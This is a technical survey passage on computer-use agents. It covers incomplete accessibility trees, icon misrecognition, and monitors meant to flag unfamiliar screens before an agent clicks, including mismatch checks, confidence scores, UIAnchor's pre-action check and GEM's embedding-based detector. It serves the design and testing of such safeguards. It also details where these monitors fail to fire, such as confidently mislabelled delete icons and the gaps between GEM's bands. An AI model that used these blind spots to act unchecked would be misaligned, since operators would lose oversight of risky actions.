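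An accessibility tree can also list an element but omit what it does. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich matched people's taps in AndroidControl to elements, they found that for 18.42% of taps, the tree marked neither the element nor anything enclosing it as tappable. Some of these taps may have hit blank areas, and others may have landed in embedded web pages, whose contents the tree omits. Still, an agent that tapped only where the tree listed a tap action would have missed almost a fifth of the taps that people made.

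An agent can detect the opposite fault, a listed action that has no effect, only by trying the action. Liu and colleagues mention such actions among the limits of Tactile, their tool layer for Mac agents, along with controls that have roles but no names and large containers without useful children. On Linux, AT-SPI reports that a program received a request to act, but not whether anything changed.

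An action can also appear to fail when it has worked. In one recording by Wang and colleagues, an agent typed "Square" into a field in the image editor GIMP. The accessibility tree omitted the new value, so the typing seemed to have failed, but a screenshot showed the word in the field. The agent then used the tree to press OK. If it had relied on the tree alone, it might have typed the word again.

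### Counting the controls that the tree leaves out

A five-step mismatch check combines several of these traces into one number, the share of visible controls that have no matching entry in the accessibility tree.

1. Capture the screenshot and the tree as close together as possible, and convert them to the same units. On a high-resolution Mac, a button at (100, 50) in the tree may be at (200, 100) in the screenshot. *ScaleCUA* (2025), which describes training data for agents on several platforms, multiplies the tree's coordinates by the screen's scale factor. Without this conversion, almost nothing matches.
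2. Run a visual detector that draws a box around each control in the screenshot. Remove duplicate boxes.
3. Collect the boxes of the visible tree nodes, leaving out any node that fills the whole screen.
4. Compare each detected box $A$ with each node's box $B$, using the two measures below.
5. Divide the number of detected controls without a match by the number of detected controls.

$$\text{containment} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|} \qquad\qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

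Containment is the share of the detected control that lies inside the node. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A good rule needs both. For example, a 24-by-24-pixel icon inside a tappable menu row of 300 by 48 pixels has an IoU of only 0.04, because the row is much larger, but its containment is 1.

Zhang and colleagues treated an element as contained if at least 85% of its area lay inside a node, and as overlapping if the IoU was at least 5%. They matched a node to an element if it was the only visible element the node contained. They left an element unmatched if it overlapped no node, with exceptions such as an icon next to matched text in a table row. For the remaining cases, they examined 150 screens, wrote additional rules and tested them on another 150. *ScaleCUA* uses a simpler rule, an IoU threshold of 15%, when it combines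 tree elements with visually detected boxes.

The painted archive toolbar shows why the in-between cases need care. Each icon measures 32 by 32 pixels, and the nameless group around them measures 136 by 36. Each icon's IoU with the group is $1{,}024 / 4{,}896 \approx 0.21$, which exceeds both thresholds. If any overlap counts as a match, all three icons match the group and the toolbar appears complete. If a node containing several controls cannot count as a match for any of them, only the search box has a match, and the unmatched share is 3/4, or 0.75.

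As a larger illustration, imagine a drawing program with six standard menu buttons and 34 tools, colour swatches and sliders that it paints itself. The detector finds all 40 controls, and six have matching nodes:

$$u = \frac{40 - 6}{40} = 0.85$$

This number is calculated from everything on the screen, including the user's own work. If ten of the unmatched "controls" are buttons in a web page that the user is sketching, the correct share for the program is 24 out of 30, or 0.80. A busier sketch would distort the result further. As with missing names, it is better to check only the control that the agent is about to click. The agent could then use the drawing program's menus without setting off an alarm, but trying to click a painted tool would set one off.

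A checker should also use the raw tree, not the cleaned version that an agent receives. The Mac pipeline in *ScaleCUA* removes nodes whose text, description and value are all empty, as well as boxes no more than two pixels wide or high. The first filter would delete the three standard but nameless buttons on the original archive toolbar, raising the unmatched share from 0 to 0.75. On a web page, the second filter would delete Flutter's one-pixel button, which could be used to fill in the tree.

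The detector adds its own errors. The one Zhang and colleagues trained reached an average precision, a score that combines finding elements and avoiding false detections, of 79.7% for icons but only 27.4% for ticked checkboxes, which it often mistook for icons or pictures. Such mistakes matter little here because a box with the wrong type still counts as a control, but missed and invented boxes change the share. Speed is less of a problem, since the detector took about 10 milliseconds on an iPhone 11. Reading the tree can take longer, between 0.24 and 0.85 seconds in a Zoom session that Liu and colleagues recorded.

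### How much do real trees leave out?

The iPhone study provides a base rate for the mismatch check. Between December 2019 and February 2020, workers collected screens from the 200 most-downloaded free apps in each of 23 categories. Forty people then marked every visible element, and Zhang and colleagues compared these marks with the elements available to the screen reader. The final collection contained 77,637 screens from 4,068 apps.

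On 59% of the screens, at least one visible element had no match in the accessibility data, and 94% of the apps had at least one such screen. The average was 5.3 unmatched elements per screen and the median was 2, so a minority of screens had very many. On 4% of screens, the app exposed nothing.

An alarm for any mismatch would therefore go off on more than half of the screens in popular apps. An alarm with a threshold on the share of unmatched elements would go off less often. The detector's test screens had about 19 marked elements each, so two unmatched elements would be a share of roughly 0.1, far below the drawing program's 0.85. But even an alarm that required the tree to be completely empty would go off on 4% of screens.

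These figures could be too high, because the human annotators marked some purely decorative elements that a screen reader does not need. They could also be too low, because the matching rules were deliberately lenient and the collection left out games, where painted controls are probably most common. Of the unmatched elements, 33% were text and 21% were pictures. Comparing the words on the screen with the words in the tree would find many of the gaps, and it requires only text recognition, not an icon detector.

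### How agent systems handle incomplete trees

Tactile uses the accessibility tree where it can. If a target has no useful entry there, it uses optical character recognition (OCR) to find the target's visible text and clicks the centre of the words. For canvases, media editors and icons without text, it falls back on the model's interpretation of the screenshot. It merges evidence from these sources only if they appear to concern the same target. A recognised word on top of an accessible button can therefore strengthen the button's label, while a word inside an opaque canvas remains a separate place to click.

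Other systems combine the tree and the screenshot differently. CUA Driver, an open-source tool, returns both by default. Wang and colleagues let the model choose between them, but tell it to use the pixels for a control that is visible on the screen if one targeted search of the tree misses it. *ScaleCUA* needs complete training data, so it runs OmniParser, a visual detector of interface elements, on system panels to recover the controls that the tree omits.

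Liu and colleagues tested Tactile with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on Mac tasks. They separated tasks whose important controls had useful accessibility data from tasks whose critical steps needed OCR or visual control.

| Share of tasks completed within 100 steps | Codex alone | Codex with Tactile |
|---|---|---|
| Useful accessibility data | 45.2% | 55.3% |
| Weak accessibility data | 27.8% | 33.3% |

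Codex did worse on programs with weak trees even without Tactile. This is the most direct evidence that poor accessibility data go together with failure, but it is limited. The percentages in the second row fit 10 successes out of 36 tasks without Tactile and 12 with it, so Tactile's gain there is probably two tasks. With so few tasks, the 17-point gap between the rows in the first column could also be chance, or the tasks in the programs with weak trees may be harder. For example, trimming a clip on a video timeline takes more precision than pressing a named button, whatever the tree contains.

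Tactile's fallbacks also have limits. OCR works poorly on low-contrast text, unusual fonts, overlapping windows and icons without words. Visual control brings back uncertainty about exactly where to click. Some programs give no reliable sign that an action worked, whether in the accessibility tree, the text or the screenshot.

In these systems, a gap in the accessibility tree changes how the agent finds its target but doesn't make it more cautious. On the painted archive toolbar, Tactile would find no accessible buttons and no words, so the model would pick an icon from the screenshot. Before the click, the runtime would already have established that the icon has no entry in the tree, no name and no text. Liu and colleagues suggest recording why structured evidence was insufficient, and that record could also be used to detect unfamiliar interfaces with almost no extra work.

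### An opaque program can be familiar

Such a record would flag some very well-known software as unfamiliar. *ScaleCUA* reports that the Mac's System Settings draws controls in private layers that have no accessibility tree, yet it is probably among the Mac programs shown most often in online instructions and screenshots. WeChat, a messaging app with more than a billion users, exposes some standard controls, but Liu and colleagues found that its chat timelines often need OCR or visual control. A model may know a popular canvas-based drawing editor just as well from tutorials, even though the accessibility tree shows it as one large rectangle.

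The accounts of System Settings also show that results depend heavily on the tool that reads the accessibility tree. Wang and colleagues tested their system on 28 Mac tasks in Clock, Safari, System Settings and Contacts. It completed 25, and about half of its tool calls used accessibility data. They pooled the calls across the four programs, so System Settings may account for few of them. Still, an agent shouldn't assume that if one tool can't read a program, no other tool can.

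A new program can expose all its controls in its accessibility data. If the parish register from the first section used standard components, its unmatched share would be near zero and the mismatch check would not flag it. This is probably common in business software, where a developer can build a new program entirely from a framework's ordinary forms and tables.

Flutter shows even more clearly that the unmatched share doesn't measure how new an app is to the model. With accessibility off, a Flutter web app that the model has never seen has an unmatched share close to 1, because the tree contains almost nothing except the hidden button. After the agent activates that button, the tree fills and the share may drop close to 0, even though the picture on the screen and the model's knowledge of the app haven't changed.

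As with missing names, the link could be stronger in software outside the app stores' most popular apps, since a developer who draws a custom toolbar may also invent custom icons. The iPhone study can't be used to check this because it covers only heavily downloaded apps. Testing it would require measuring the unmatched share in both popular and obscure programs with the same detector and the same reader.

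### Does the framework affect success?

An unseen framework might also make an agent fail for reasons unrelated to the accessibility tree, such as menus that open in an unusual way. The available comparisons group results by application or tree quality, which makes the framework's own effect hard to isolate.

For *Are We There Yet?* (2026), Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues collected 1,258 commands that eight blind people gave to an agent in 12 desktop applications. GPT-5, a model from 2025, completed 52.5% of them. Success varied between applications, and the researchers suggest that application structure, the visibility of controls and the type of task all affect it. "Structure" could include the framework, but it could also include the depth of the menus.

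The agents received both a screenshot and the accessibility tree, yet 24.6% of GPT-5's unsuccessful attempts involved actions that the current interface did not support, such as pressing a control that did not exist. These errors were frequent even in well-known programs such as Word, Excel and OneNote. Asked to protect a Word document with a password, GPT-5 looked for the command under the Home tab, but the correct path went through the Review tab. An unknown framework or program is not a plausible cause here. The relevant controls were often behind another tab or menu, which a mismatch check would not cover.

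Wang and colleagues measured how well an agent works without accessibility data. On 361 tasks in Linux programs, GPT-5.4's score fell from 65.6% to 62.8%, and the average number of steps rose from 28.6 to 33.3. The small loss is encouraging for programs with empty accessibility trees, but the agent could also write code and run commands, so it could finish some tasks without using the interface. An agent limited to clicking and typing might lose much more.

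Their results by application are weak evidence about frameworks, because the pattern depends at least as much on the model and the step limit. With their interface instead of CUA Driver, Gemini 3.8 Flash gained 30 points in LibreOffice Calc, 38 in Impress and 43 in Writer, three programs that share one framework. But Grok 4.7 gained most in GIMP, with 27 points, and gained 14 in Impress. Much of Gemini's gain came from tasks on which it had used up its 100 steps with CUA Driver. Their test set also contains only one program for some frameworks. VLC uses Qt and VS Code uses Electron, so a difference between their results could come from the tasks, playing videos and editing code, instead of the frameworks.

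Flutter's hidden button would allow a better experiment. Researchers could give an agent the same tasks in the same web apps with accessibility off and on, using some apps the model probably knows and some written after its training. Comparing the two settings would measure the effect of the accessibility tree, since the pixels would stay the same. Comparing the old apps with the new ones would roughly estimate the effect of newness.

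## Can a screenshot show that an icon or layout is unfamiliar?

If the contractor paints the archive toolbar as pixels, the accessibility tree has no entries for its icons, and the agent has to choose one from the screenshot alone. It must find the icon, which is 32 by 32 pixels, and recognise its shape, such as a box with a stroke across it. It must also know what the icon does in this program, which is to delete records permanently. An agent can find and recognise the icon correctly and still delete the invoices by mistake, so a useful warning would have to be about what the icon does.

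### Finding, recognising and knowing

Current tools find most icons, but not all. *UIAnchor* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone agent that first divides the screenshot into candidate elements. In the paper's tests on ScreenSpot-v2, a public set of screenshots with marked targets, this step found 91.5% of the icons in mobile apps, 85.7% of those in desktop programs and 80.3% of those on web pages. OmniParser, the visual detector that *ScaleCUA* uses, found fewer of the mobile icons (85.3%) but more of the desktop ones (92.1%). An icon that the detector misses gets no label or confidence score, so a monitor that relies on those scores can't warn about it.

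Other tests measure whether a model clicks the right element when given an instruction. *GUI-G²* (Tang, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for training models to click accurately, lists earlier models' results on one such test, the original ScreenSpot. The table shows the percentage of correct clicks for three of those models.

| Model | Mobile text | Mobile icons | Desktop text | Desktop icons | Web text | Web icons |
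|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeClick (2024) | 78.0 | 52.0 | 72.2 | 30.0 | 55.7 | 32.5 |
| OS-Atlas-7B (2024) | 93.0 | 72.9 | 91.8 | 62.9 | 90.9 | 74.3 |
| UI-TARS-7B (2025) | 94.5 | 85.2 | 95.9 | 85.7 | 90.0 | 83.5 |

Icons were harder than text for every model on every platform. On phones, UI-TARS-7B missed 14.8% of the icons and 5.5% of the text elements. On desktops, the gap between icons and text shrank from 42 percentage points to 10 between the first model and the last. Zhou and colleagues describe static tests of this kind as close to saturation, so models from 2026 probably miss fewer icons than those in the table.

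A wrong click on ScreenSpot doesn't show which of the three judgements failed. *GUI Knowledge Bench* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to find the control by drawing a red box around it. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about what the control does. The benchmark's 3,483 questions, which also cover other kinds of knowledge, come from 292 applications on six platforms. The models tested could generally identify what individual controls do, but had more trouble predicting which screenshot would follow a click marked on the current one.

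This result is encouraging for ordinary software. Shi and colleagues give examples of icons with conventional meanings, such as three vertical dots for settings and a speech bubble for messages. Many of their screenshots come from existing benchmarks and YouTube tutorials, so the result probably doesn't carry over to a toolbar that a contractor designed for a single customer.

An unfamiliar icon can also consist entirely of familiar parts. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, studied vision encoders, the components that turn an image into numbers for a model. They used stock icons for abstract ideas and traced which internal features contributed to each answer. For "angry", features for concrete things such as fire contributed to the abstract meaning, and the researchers confirmed by intervening on such features that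 they played a causal part. If encoders process toolbar icons in the same way, the archive icons would activate features for "box" and "arrow", which would suggest whatever boxes and arrows usually mean. None of these activations would be unusual for the model. The stock icons weren't working controls, though, so the study doesn't show how agents read toolbars.

### What a confidence score measures

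An icon classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels. It gives each label $i$ a raw score $z_i$ and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The highest probability serves as the confidence. Suppose a classifier with four labels examines two of the archive icons and produces these invented values:

| Label | Arrow pointing in (stores): raw score | Probability | Diagonal stroke (deletes): raw score | Probability |
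|---|---|---|---|---|
| Import | 2.0 | 39% | 1.0 | 2% |
| Download | 1.8 | 32% | 1.0 | 2% |
| Archive | 1.5 | 24% | 5.0 | 96% |
| Delete | 0.0 | 5% | 0.0 | 1% |

An agent that pauses below 50% would pause at the storage icon, which is the right one, and press the delete icon without hesitation.

The storage icon's low score comes partly from the list of labels. "Import", "download" and "archive" all involve putting something into a container, so the probability is split among them. A single label covering all three would score 95%. An icon can also score low because it is small or blurred, even when its function is obvious from its surroundings.

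The high score for the delete icon has a different cause. Softmax compares labels with each other, and the probabilities must add up to 100% even if no label fits. They depend only on the differences between the raw scores, so scores of 5, 1, 1 and 0 give the top label the same 96% as −5, −9, −9 and −10, although in the second case the classifier found little evidence for any label. A monitor can also check the raw scores, or the classifier can have an extra label for "none of these". Neither helps if the contractor's delete icon strongly resembles a standard archive icon.

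A captioner writes a label in its own words instead of choosing from a list. Its confidence can be the product of the probabilities of the words:

$$P(w_1, \ldots, w_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1}, \text{image})$$

Suppose the model assigns "archive" a probability of 0.45, and the words of "move to storage" probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5. Both labels are correct, but multiplying the word probabilities gives the longer one a score of only 0.27. The geometric mean, $0.27^{1/3} \approx 0.65$, corrects for length and ranks the longer label higher. A threshold chosen for one formula may therefore not work for the other.

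Developers can check whether such scores are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the labels with 90% confidence are right. But the check requires icons whose functions they already know, and these mostly come from known apps. Scores that are calibrated on those icons may not be calibrated on the archive toolbar.

### Nearby text first, then the picture

Where possible, UIAnchor labels icons from nearby text instead of guessing from the drawing. It finds the text nearest each icon, measured from edge to edge, and treats it as context if the gap is under 60 pixels. If that text is informative, such as "Share", UIAnchor takes the label from it. Otherwise, it passes the icon and its surroundings to a fine-tuned version of Florence-2, a small vision model, which returns a function label with a confidence score.

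The distance rule suits icons with captions, but it can mislabel icons on a toolbar without them. Suppose the nearest text to the archive icons is the hint "Search records", which starts 8 pixels inside the search box. The gaps between the icons and the hint are then 108 pixels for storage, 72 for retrieval and 36 for deletion. Only the delete icon is within 60 pixels, so the parser could label it as a search button. At 70% of the original scale, the gaps shrink to about 76, 50 and 25 pixels, so the parser could label the retrieval icon as a search button too, even though its function hasn't changed.

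Zhou and colleagues designed the rule for phones, where, by their figures, 60 pixels is about 3 millimetres. On a desktop monitor with 96 pixels per inch, 60 pixels is about 16 millimetres, enough to reach well past a neighbouring icon, so a desktop version would need a different threshold.

They write that the parser's confidence scores allow later parts of the system to rank candidates, abstain or look again before an error spreads. But they report no test of the scores as a warning, such as whether low scores come before wrong labels or wrong clicks. The check that UIAnchor performs before each action uses another number:

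$$C = 0.6\,S + 0.4\,F$$

$S$ is the similarity between the planner's description of its target and the text the parser attached to a candidate element. $F$ is a rating of the situation, including whether the target is visible, a pop-up is in the way and the right app is open. If $C$ is 0.7 or more, the agent acts. If $C$ is 0.3 or less, the agent plans again. In between, it acts and logs the action so it can be checked later.

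With these weights, an unknown icon would almost never stop the agent. If the app is open and nothing is in the way, $F$ is 1 and adds 0.4 to $C$, which therefore stays above 0.3 even when the icon's label has nothing in common with the plan ($S = 0$). The agent then presses the icon and logs the press. A wrong label can do more harm. If Florence-2 labels the delete icon "archive" and the plan is to "archive the invoices", $S$ might be 0.8. $C$ would then be 0.88, which UIAnchor counts as high certainty, and the agent would press the delete icon.

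Adding the controller that runs this check raised success on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks, from 62.9% to 67.2%. On 37 tasks in nine apps that were absent from training, it raised success from 50.4% to 61.1%. These gains are weak evidence that the check before the action works, because the controller also examines the screen after each action and recovers from mistakes. Removing the controller lowered success most on tasks that involved brief notifications, data entry and editing, where keeping track of what has happened matters more than reading icons.

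### When the current screen is not enough

Some icons remain ambiguous even to a system that recognises every shape. Shao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HATS*, a method for generating training data for agents, describe three sources of ambiguity:

- **Context.** Identical plus icons can have different functions in different places.
- **Sequence.** An operation can succeed only after some earlier step.
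- **Look-alikes.** Elements that look similar can lead to different outcomes.

The archive toolbar's storage icon could have three problems. It might store invoices on one page and letter templates on another, it might do nothing until the user selects a record, and it looks much like the delete icon. A classifier that receives only the cropped drawing can't detect the first two problems, because it gives identical drawings identical scores.

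Such actions are also rare in the data that agents learn from. Shao and colleagues report that when software explores apps by acting at random, over 70% of the recordings amount to trivial actions, such as opening a menu or going back. To find the difficult ones, their system explores an app, writes an instruction for what it did, follows that instruction from the same starting point, and compares the two sequences. With $A$ as the original actions and $B$ as the replayed ones, the score is

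$$R(A,B) = \frac{\text{number of actions in } A \text{ with an equivalent in } B}{\text{number of actions in } A}.$$

Suppose the system opens last year's folder, selects the invoices and presses the storage icon, then writes "Open last year's folder, select the invoices and press the box icon". When it replays the task from this instruction, it presses the delete icon instead. Two of the three actions match, so $R \approx 0.67$, below the required 0.7. The system adds detail to the instruction, perhaps "the leftmost box icon", and tries again. It also steers later exploration towards actions like the one that failed to match.

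This measure requires pressing the icons, so it can't protect the agent the first time it uses a program with real records. But the firm could run the procedure on a copy of the archive program with dummy records, and give the agent a list of icons whose descriptions had led to the wrong action. The agent could then check the list before pressing anything.

InternVL2-4B, a small open model, completed 22.6% of AndroidWorld tasks after training on HATS data, compared with 11.3% after training on data from an earlier random-exploration method. HATS both targets ambiguous actions and checks its instructions more carefully, so the result doesn't show how many of an agent's failures come from ambiguity.

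Zhong, Mallavarapu and Nie (2025), in *Caption*, come closer to measuring the information missing from the current screen. Their tool names unlabelled Android buttons by pressing each one and showing a language model the screens before and after. They give examples of buttons whose purpose became clear only on the second screen, including some that did not do what their appearance implied.

Seven people compared Caption's labels with alternatives for 402 image buttons. The researchers then examined the buttons for which a rater had rejected both labels, and excluded 43 buttons. The raters preferred Caption's labels in 52.2% of comparisons with labels written by human annotators, and preferred the human labels in 25.7%. They also preferred Caption's labels to those of a language model that used only the first screen, but by a much narrower margin, 39.5% to 34.3%.

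The narrower comparison is the better measure of how much the next screen helps, because human labels also differ in wording and care. It suggests that the first screen is enough for many buttons and that the second helps with a minority. The raters agreed only moderately, and their preference for a label doesn't prove that it is correct.

Even the next screen wouldn't always show what an icon does. In the archive program, storage and deletion both remove the selected invoices from the list. The two resulting screens could be identical, and Caption might label both icons "remove selected records".

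### Comparing a screen with known ones

An operator can also ask whether the whole screen resembles screens that the agent has handled before. One method passes the screenshot through an image encoder $g$, which returns a list of numbers called an embedding. It then finds the nearest embedding among the known screens $r_1, \ldots, r_n$:

$$d(s) = \min_i \left(1 - \cos\big(g(s), g(r_i)\big)\right)$$

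A distance near 0 means the encoder produces almost the same embedding for the screenshot and some known screen. Averaging the distances to the five nearest screens makes the result less dependent on one accidental match. The encoder can be separate from the agent, and distances in the agent's own embeddings are a related signal.

The operator can remove some known apps from the collection, measure how far their screens are from the remaining ones, and set the threshold at the distance that 5% of the removed screens exceed. Removing individual screens instead would leave near-copies from the same apps in the collection. The measured distances would then be too small, and the threshold would be so low that screens from any app outside the collection would be flagged as unfamiliar.

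A second method ignores the pixels and compares the arrangement of elements. It records each element's type and box, pairs the boxes on the new screen with those on a known one, and averages their IoU, the overlap measure from the mismatch check. Both methods can react strongly to changes that leave every function as it was, and weakly to a change that matters:

| Change | Effect on the comparison | Does any function change? |
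|---|---|---|
| Dark theme | Most pixels change, but the boxes stay where they were | No |
| Page scaled to 70% | A 100-by-40 button at (600, 300) becomes a 70-by-28 button at (420, 210), so its IoU is 0 | No |
| German instead of English | "Settings" becomes "Einstellungen"; a button that grows from 80 to 120 pixels wide has an IoU of 0.67 | No |
| Arabic instead of English | The layout is usually mirrored, so a toolbar on the left moves to the right | No |
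| Storage and delete icons swap places | The boxes are identical, and few pixels change | Yes |

The operator can easily prevent some of these false alarms by expressing positions as fractions of the page's size, which cancels the effect of uniform scaling, or by collecting known screens in several themes and languages. But a comparison that treats mirrored layouts as matches will also fail to flag an unfamiliar program whose layout mirrors a known one.

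The last row is harder to fix. In a 640 by 480 pixel window, the three archive icons cover 3,072 of the 307,200 pixels, or 1%. The rest might be an ordinary list of records with a search box. A whole-screen comparison would find many similar screens, such as file managers and mail programs, and classify the archive program as familiar.

### Do harmless visual changes cause wrong clicks?

A layout alarm that reacts to theme and scale is useful only if those changes affect agents. In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) used saved web pages to test whether they do. They took 390 steps from recorded tasks and displayed each page in four versions: the original, one with a random visual style and rearranged buttons, one scaled to 70%, and one with smaller text. The model had to click the same target in every version.

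They tested three open seven-billion-parameter models based on Qwen2.5-VL, using two types of instruction, both with and without written reasoning. This gave 12 comparisons and 4,680 pairs of clicks for each change. The table counts the pairs in which one click hit the target and the other missed.

| Change | Pairs with a different outcome | From right to wrong | From wrong to right | Comparisons with a significant loss |
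|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled to 70% | 15.5% | 485 | 241 | 9 of 12 |
| New style and button order | 14.9% | 378 | 320 | 1 of 12 |
| Smaller text | 10.7% | 267 | 233 | 0 of 12 |

Scaling lowered accuracy by about 5 points overall and restyling by about 1, yet the two changed almost the same number of individual outcomes. A warning that treated both changes as equally serious would overstate the average risk from restyling. But the instability might still be a useful signal, so an agent could process the same screenshot at two sizes before clicking and pause if it chose different controls. *GUI-Perturbed* doesn't test such a warning, and its figures count only hits and misses, so they don't show how often the chosen control would differ.

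The type of instruction mattered much more than any visual change. On the original pages, the models hit the target 87% to 93% of the time when the instruction named it, as in "Click on 'Submit'". They hit it 35% to 66% of the time when the instruction gave its position relative to another element, such as "the button above 'Email'". Models sometimes failed because they matched words, for example by clicking the label "First Name" instead of the field below it.

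Wang and colleagues conclude that the models match elements by shape, position and colour more than by function. They call this the "white rectangle problem" because a model can confuse the formula bar in Google Sheets with a browser's search bar, as both are white rectangles near the top of the screen. They also found that on scaled pages, models sometimes clicked where the target had been at full size.

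Those clicks support the claim about position, but the evidence about function is weaker. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test understanding of function in isolation. Scaling to 70% also halves the area of each target, which may explain some of the loss. And they didn't test leading commercial models, which may do better. If the claim holds for stronger models too, warnings based on appearance would be less reliable, because the resemblance that leads the model to the wrong control would also make that control look familiar to the monitor.

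### The three icons on the archive toolbar

Most of these signals would not show that anything on the archive toolbar is unfamiliar. The three icons have clear outlines, so a detector would probably find them all. The icons are made of ordinary parts, the window looks like many others, and a classifier could be most confident about the icon it gets wrong.

A more promising check looks for nearly identical icons on the same screen. Suppose the three drawings share the same box, and the storage and delete icons differ in only 60 of their 1,024 pixels, so they match on 94%. A monitor could flag any icon that has no caption and matches a neighbour on more than 90% of its pixels. This rule requires no training data or interpretation of the icons, and it would flag the pair before the agent pressed either one.

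The rule would also give warnings in well-known software. A word processor's buttons for aligning text left, centre and right look nearly identical, but almost any model can identify their functions. Also requiring low confidence from the classifier would remove many of these false alarms. But in the invented example above, it would cancel the warning for the delete icon, which the classifier labelled "archive" with 96% confidence. If the contractor added tooltips, hovering over the icons would reveal their functions, but the first screenshot doesn't show whether there are any.

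## Can a model's internal representations flag an unfamiliar screen?

The archive program's window resembles many others, so a comparison of whole screenshots would probably class it as familiar. A monitor can also examine the numbers the agent's own model computes while it processes the screen. The model passes the screenshot and the user's instruction through a series of layers, each of which produces an embedding, a list of numbers like the one an image encoder returns. Inputs that the model processes in similar ways tend to have similar embeddings. Because training shapes these numbers, an embedding unlike those of the training examples might show that a screen is new to this particular model, which a separate encoder can't show.

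### Distance from the training data or doubt about the answer

Detectors that use a model's internals or output probabilities fall into two families. Those in the first family measure how far a new embedding lies from the embeddings of training examples. The simplest takes the average of the training embeddings, called the centroid, and computes the straight-line distance to it. The Mahalanobis distance also takes into account how much the training examples vary in each direction:

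$$M(h) = (h - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)$$

Here $h$ is the new embedding, $\mu$ is the centroid and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes the variation. A deviation of 4 adds 1 to $M$ in a direction where the training examples have a standard deviation of 4, but 64 where the standard deviation is 0.5.

Detectors in the second family look for doubt in the model's output. The model generates $k$ candidate answers with probabilities $P_1, \ldots, P_k$. Top-k confidence is the largest of these probabilities. Output entropy measures how evenly the model divides its probability among the candidates:

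$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{k} \tilde P_j \log \tilde P_j, \qquad \tilde P_j = \frac{P_j}{\sum_i P_i}$$

Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 to pressing the archive program's storage, retrieval and delete icons. Its top-k confidence is 0.30. When the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, they become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their entropy is 0.90, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three answers. Other detectors in this family compare repeated answers, as *SafeGround* (2026) does with sampled click positions.

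Neither confidence-based nor distance-based methods detect unfamiliarity directly. As with the icon classifier, confidence can be high in a new program and low in a well-known one. A large distance shows that the input differs from the training examples in some way, but the difference may be unrelated to how the controls work.

### How GEM sets its boundary

Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, tested both families on computer-use agents and proposed a detector of their own. GEM stands for Gaussian embedding modeling. It examines the screenshot and the instruction together, so an unusual request can trigger an alarm on a well-known screen. The method has six steps:

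1. Pass each training pair, a screenshot $s_i$ and an instruction $x_i$, through an encoder layer of the agent's model to get an embedding $e_i$.
2. Average the $k$ embeddings to find their centroid, $c = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i e_i$.
3. Compute each pair's distance from the centroid, $d_i = \lVert e_i - c \rVert_2$.
4. Fit a Gaussian mixture to the distances. This model describes their distribution as a weighted sum of $m$ bell curves $N$, with weights $\pi_j$, centres $\mu_j$ and standard deviations $\sigma_j$:

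$$p(d) = \pi_1 N(d;\, \mu_1, \sigma_1) + \cdots + \pi_m N(d;\, \mu_m, \sigma_m)$$

5. Repeat step 4 for several values of $m$ and keep the one with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a good fit and penalises extra curves:

$$\text{BIC}(m) = -2 \log \mathcal{L}_m + m \log k$$

6. Draw a band from $\mu_j - n\sigma_j$ to $\mu_j + n\sigma_j$ around each centre. When the agent meets a new screen, compute its distance from $c$ and flag it if the distance lies outside every band.

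The expectation–maximisation algorithm fits the curves in step 4. It starts from a guess at each curve's weight, centre and spread, and calculates the probability that each distance belongs to each curve. It then recomputes those three values from the distances, weighted by the probabilities. It repeats the two calculations until the fit stops improving.

The penalty in step 5 is lighter than the standard BIC penalty, which counts every parameter the model has to estimate. This mixture has $3m - 1$ parameters, but the published formula counts only the $m$ curves. Suppose there are 10,000 training pairs and a third curve raises the log-likelihood by 10. The first term then falls by 20 and the published penalty rises by only 9.2, so GEM adds the curve. The standard penalty would rise by 27.6, so GEM would stop at two curves. If the code follows the published formula, GEM may therefore use more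 bands than the standard criterion would allow, and each extra band is another range of distances in which it accepts a screen.

In the longer preprint, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) set $n$ to 3. They tried values from 1 to 5 and found the highest accuracy at 2 on all platforms, but considered 3 a reasonable choice.

As an invented example, suppose the training distances form two groups, one centred on 40 with a standard deviation of 0.67 and the other on 50 with a standard deviation of 1.33. With $n = 3$, the bands run from 38 to 42 and from 46 to 54. GEM accepts a new screen at distance 47 because it is inside the second band. It flags a screen at 44, which is in the gap between the bands, even though that screen is closer to the centroid than every screen in the second group. A detector with a single cut-off at 54 would accept both. GEM would also flag a screen at 30 for being too close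 to the centroid.

### How well the detectors separated datasets

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, on AITZ, a dataset of tasks recorded in more than 70 Android apps. They treated AITZ's test samples as familiar and samples from eight other datasets as unfamiliar. Four of those datasets contain phone screens, two desktop screens and two web pages.

They first tested five existing detectors. In the table below, "last layer" and "best layer" are distances to the centroid in the model's final layer and in the layer that worked best. The TV score, a method from research on mathematical reasoning, measures how irregularly an embedding changes from layer to layer. Familiar samples are the positive class, so FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar samples that a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones.

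| Detector | Phone: AUROC | Phone: FPR95 | Desktop: AUROC | Desktop: FPR95 | Web: AUROC | Web: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV score | 0.54 | 98.0% | 0.60 | 85.4% | 0.60 | 89.5% |
| Last layer | 0.51 | 76.5% | 0.64 | 68.7% | 0.68 | 74.6% |
| Best layer | 0.76 | 48.9% | 0.90 | 45.6% | 0.90 | 31.8% |
| Top-k confidence | 0.67 | 85.1% | 0.58 | 93.6% | 0.57 | 94.4% |
| Output entropy | 0.67 | 92.7% | 0.58 | 86.2% | 0.57 | 86.7% |

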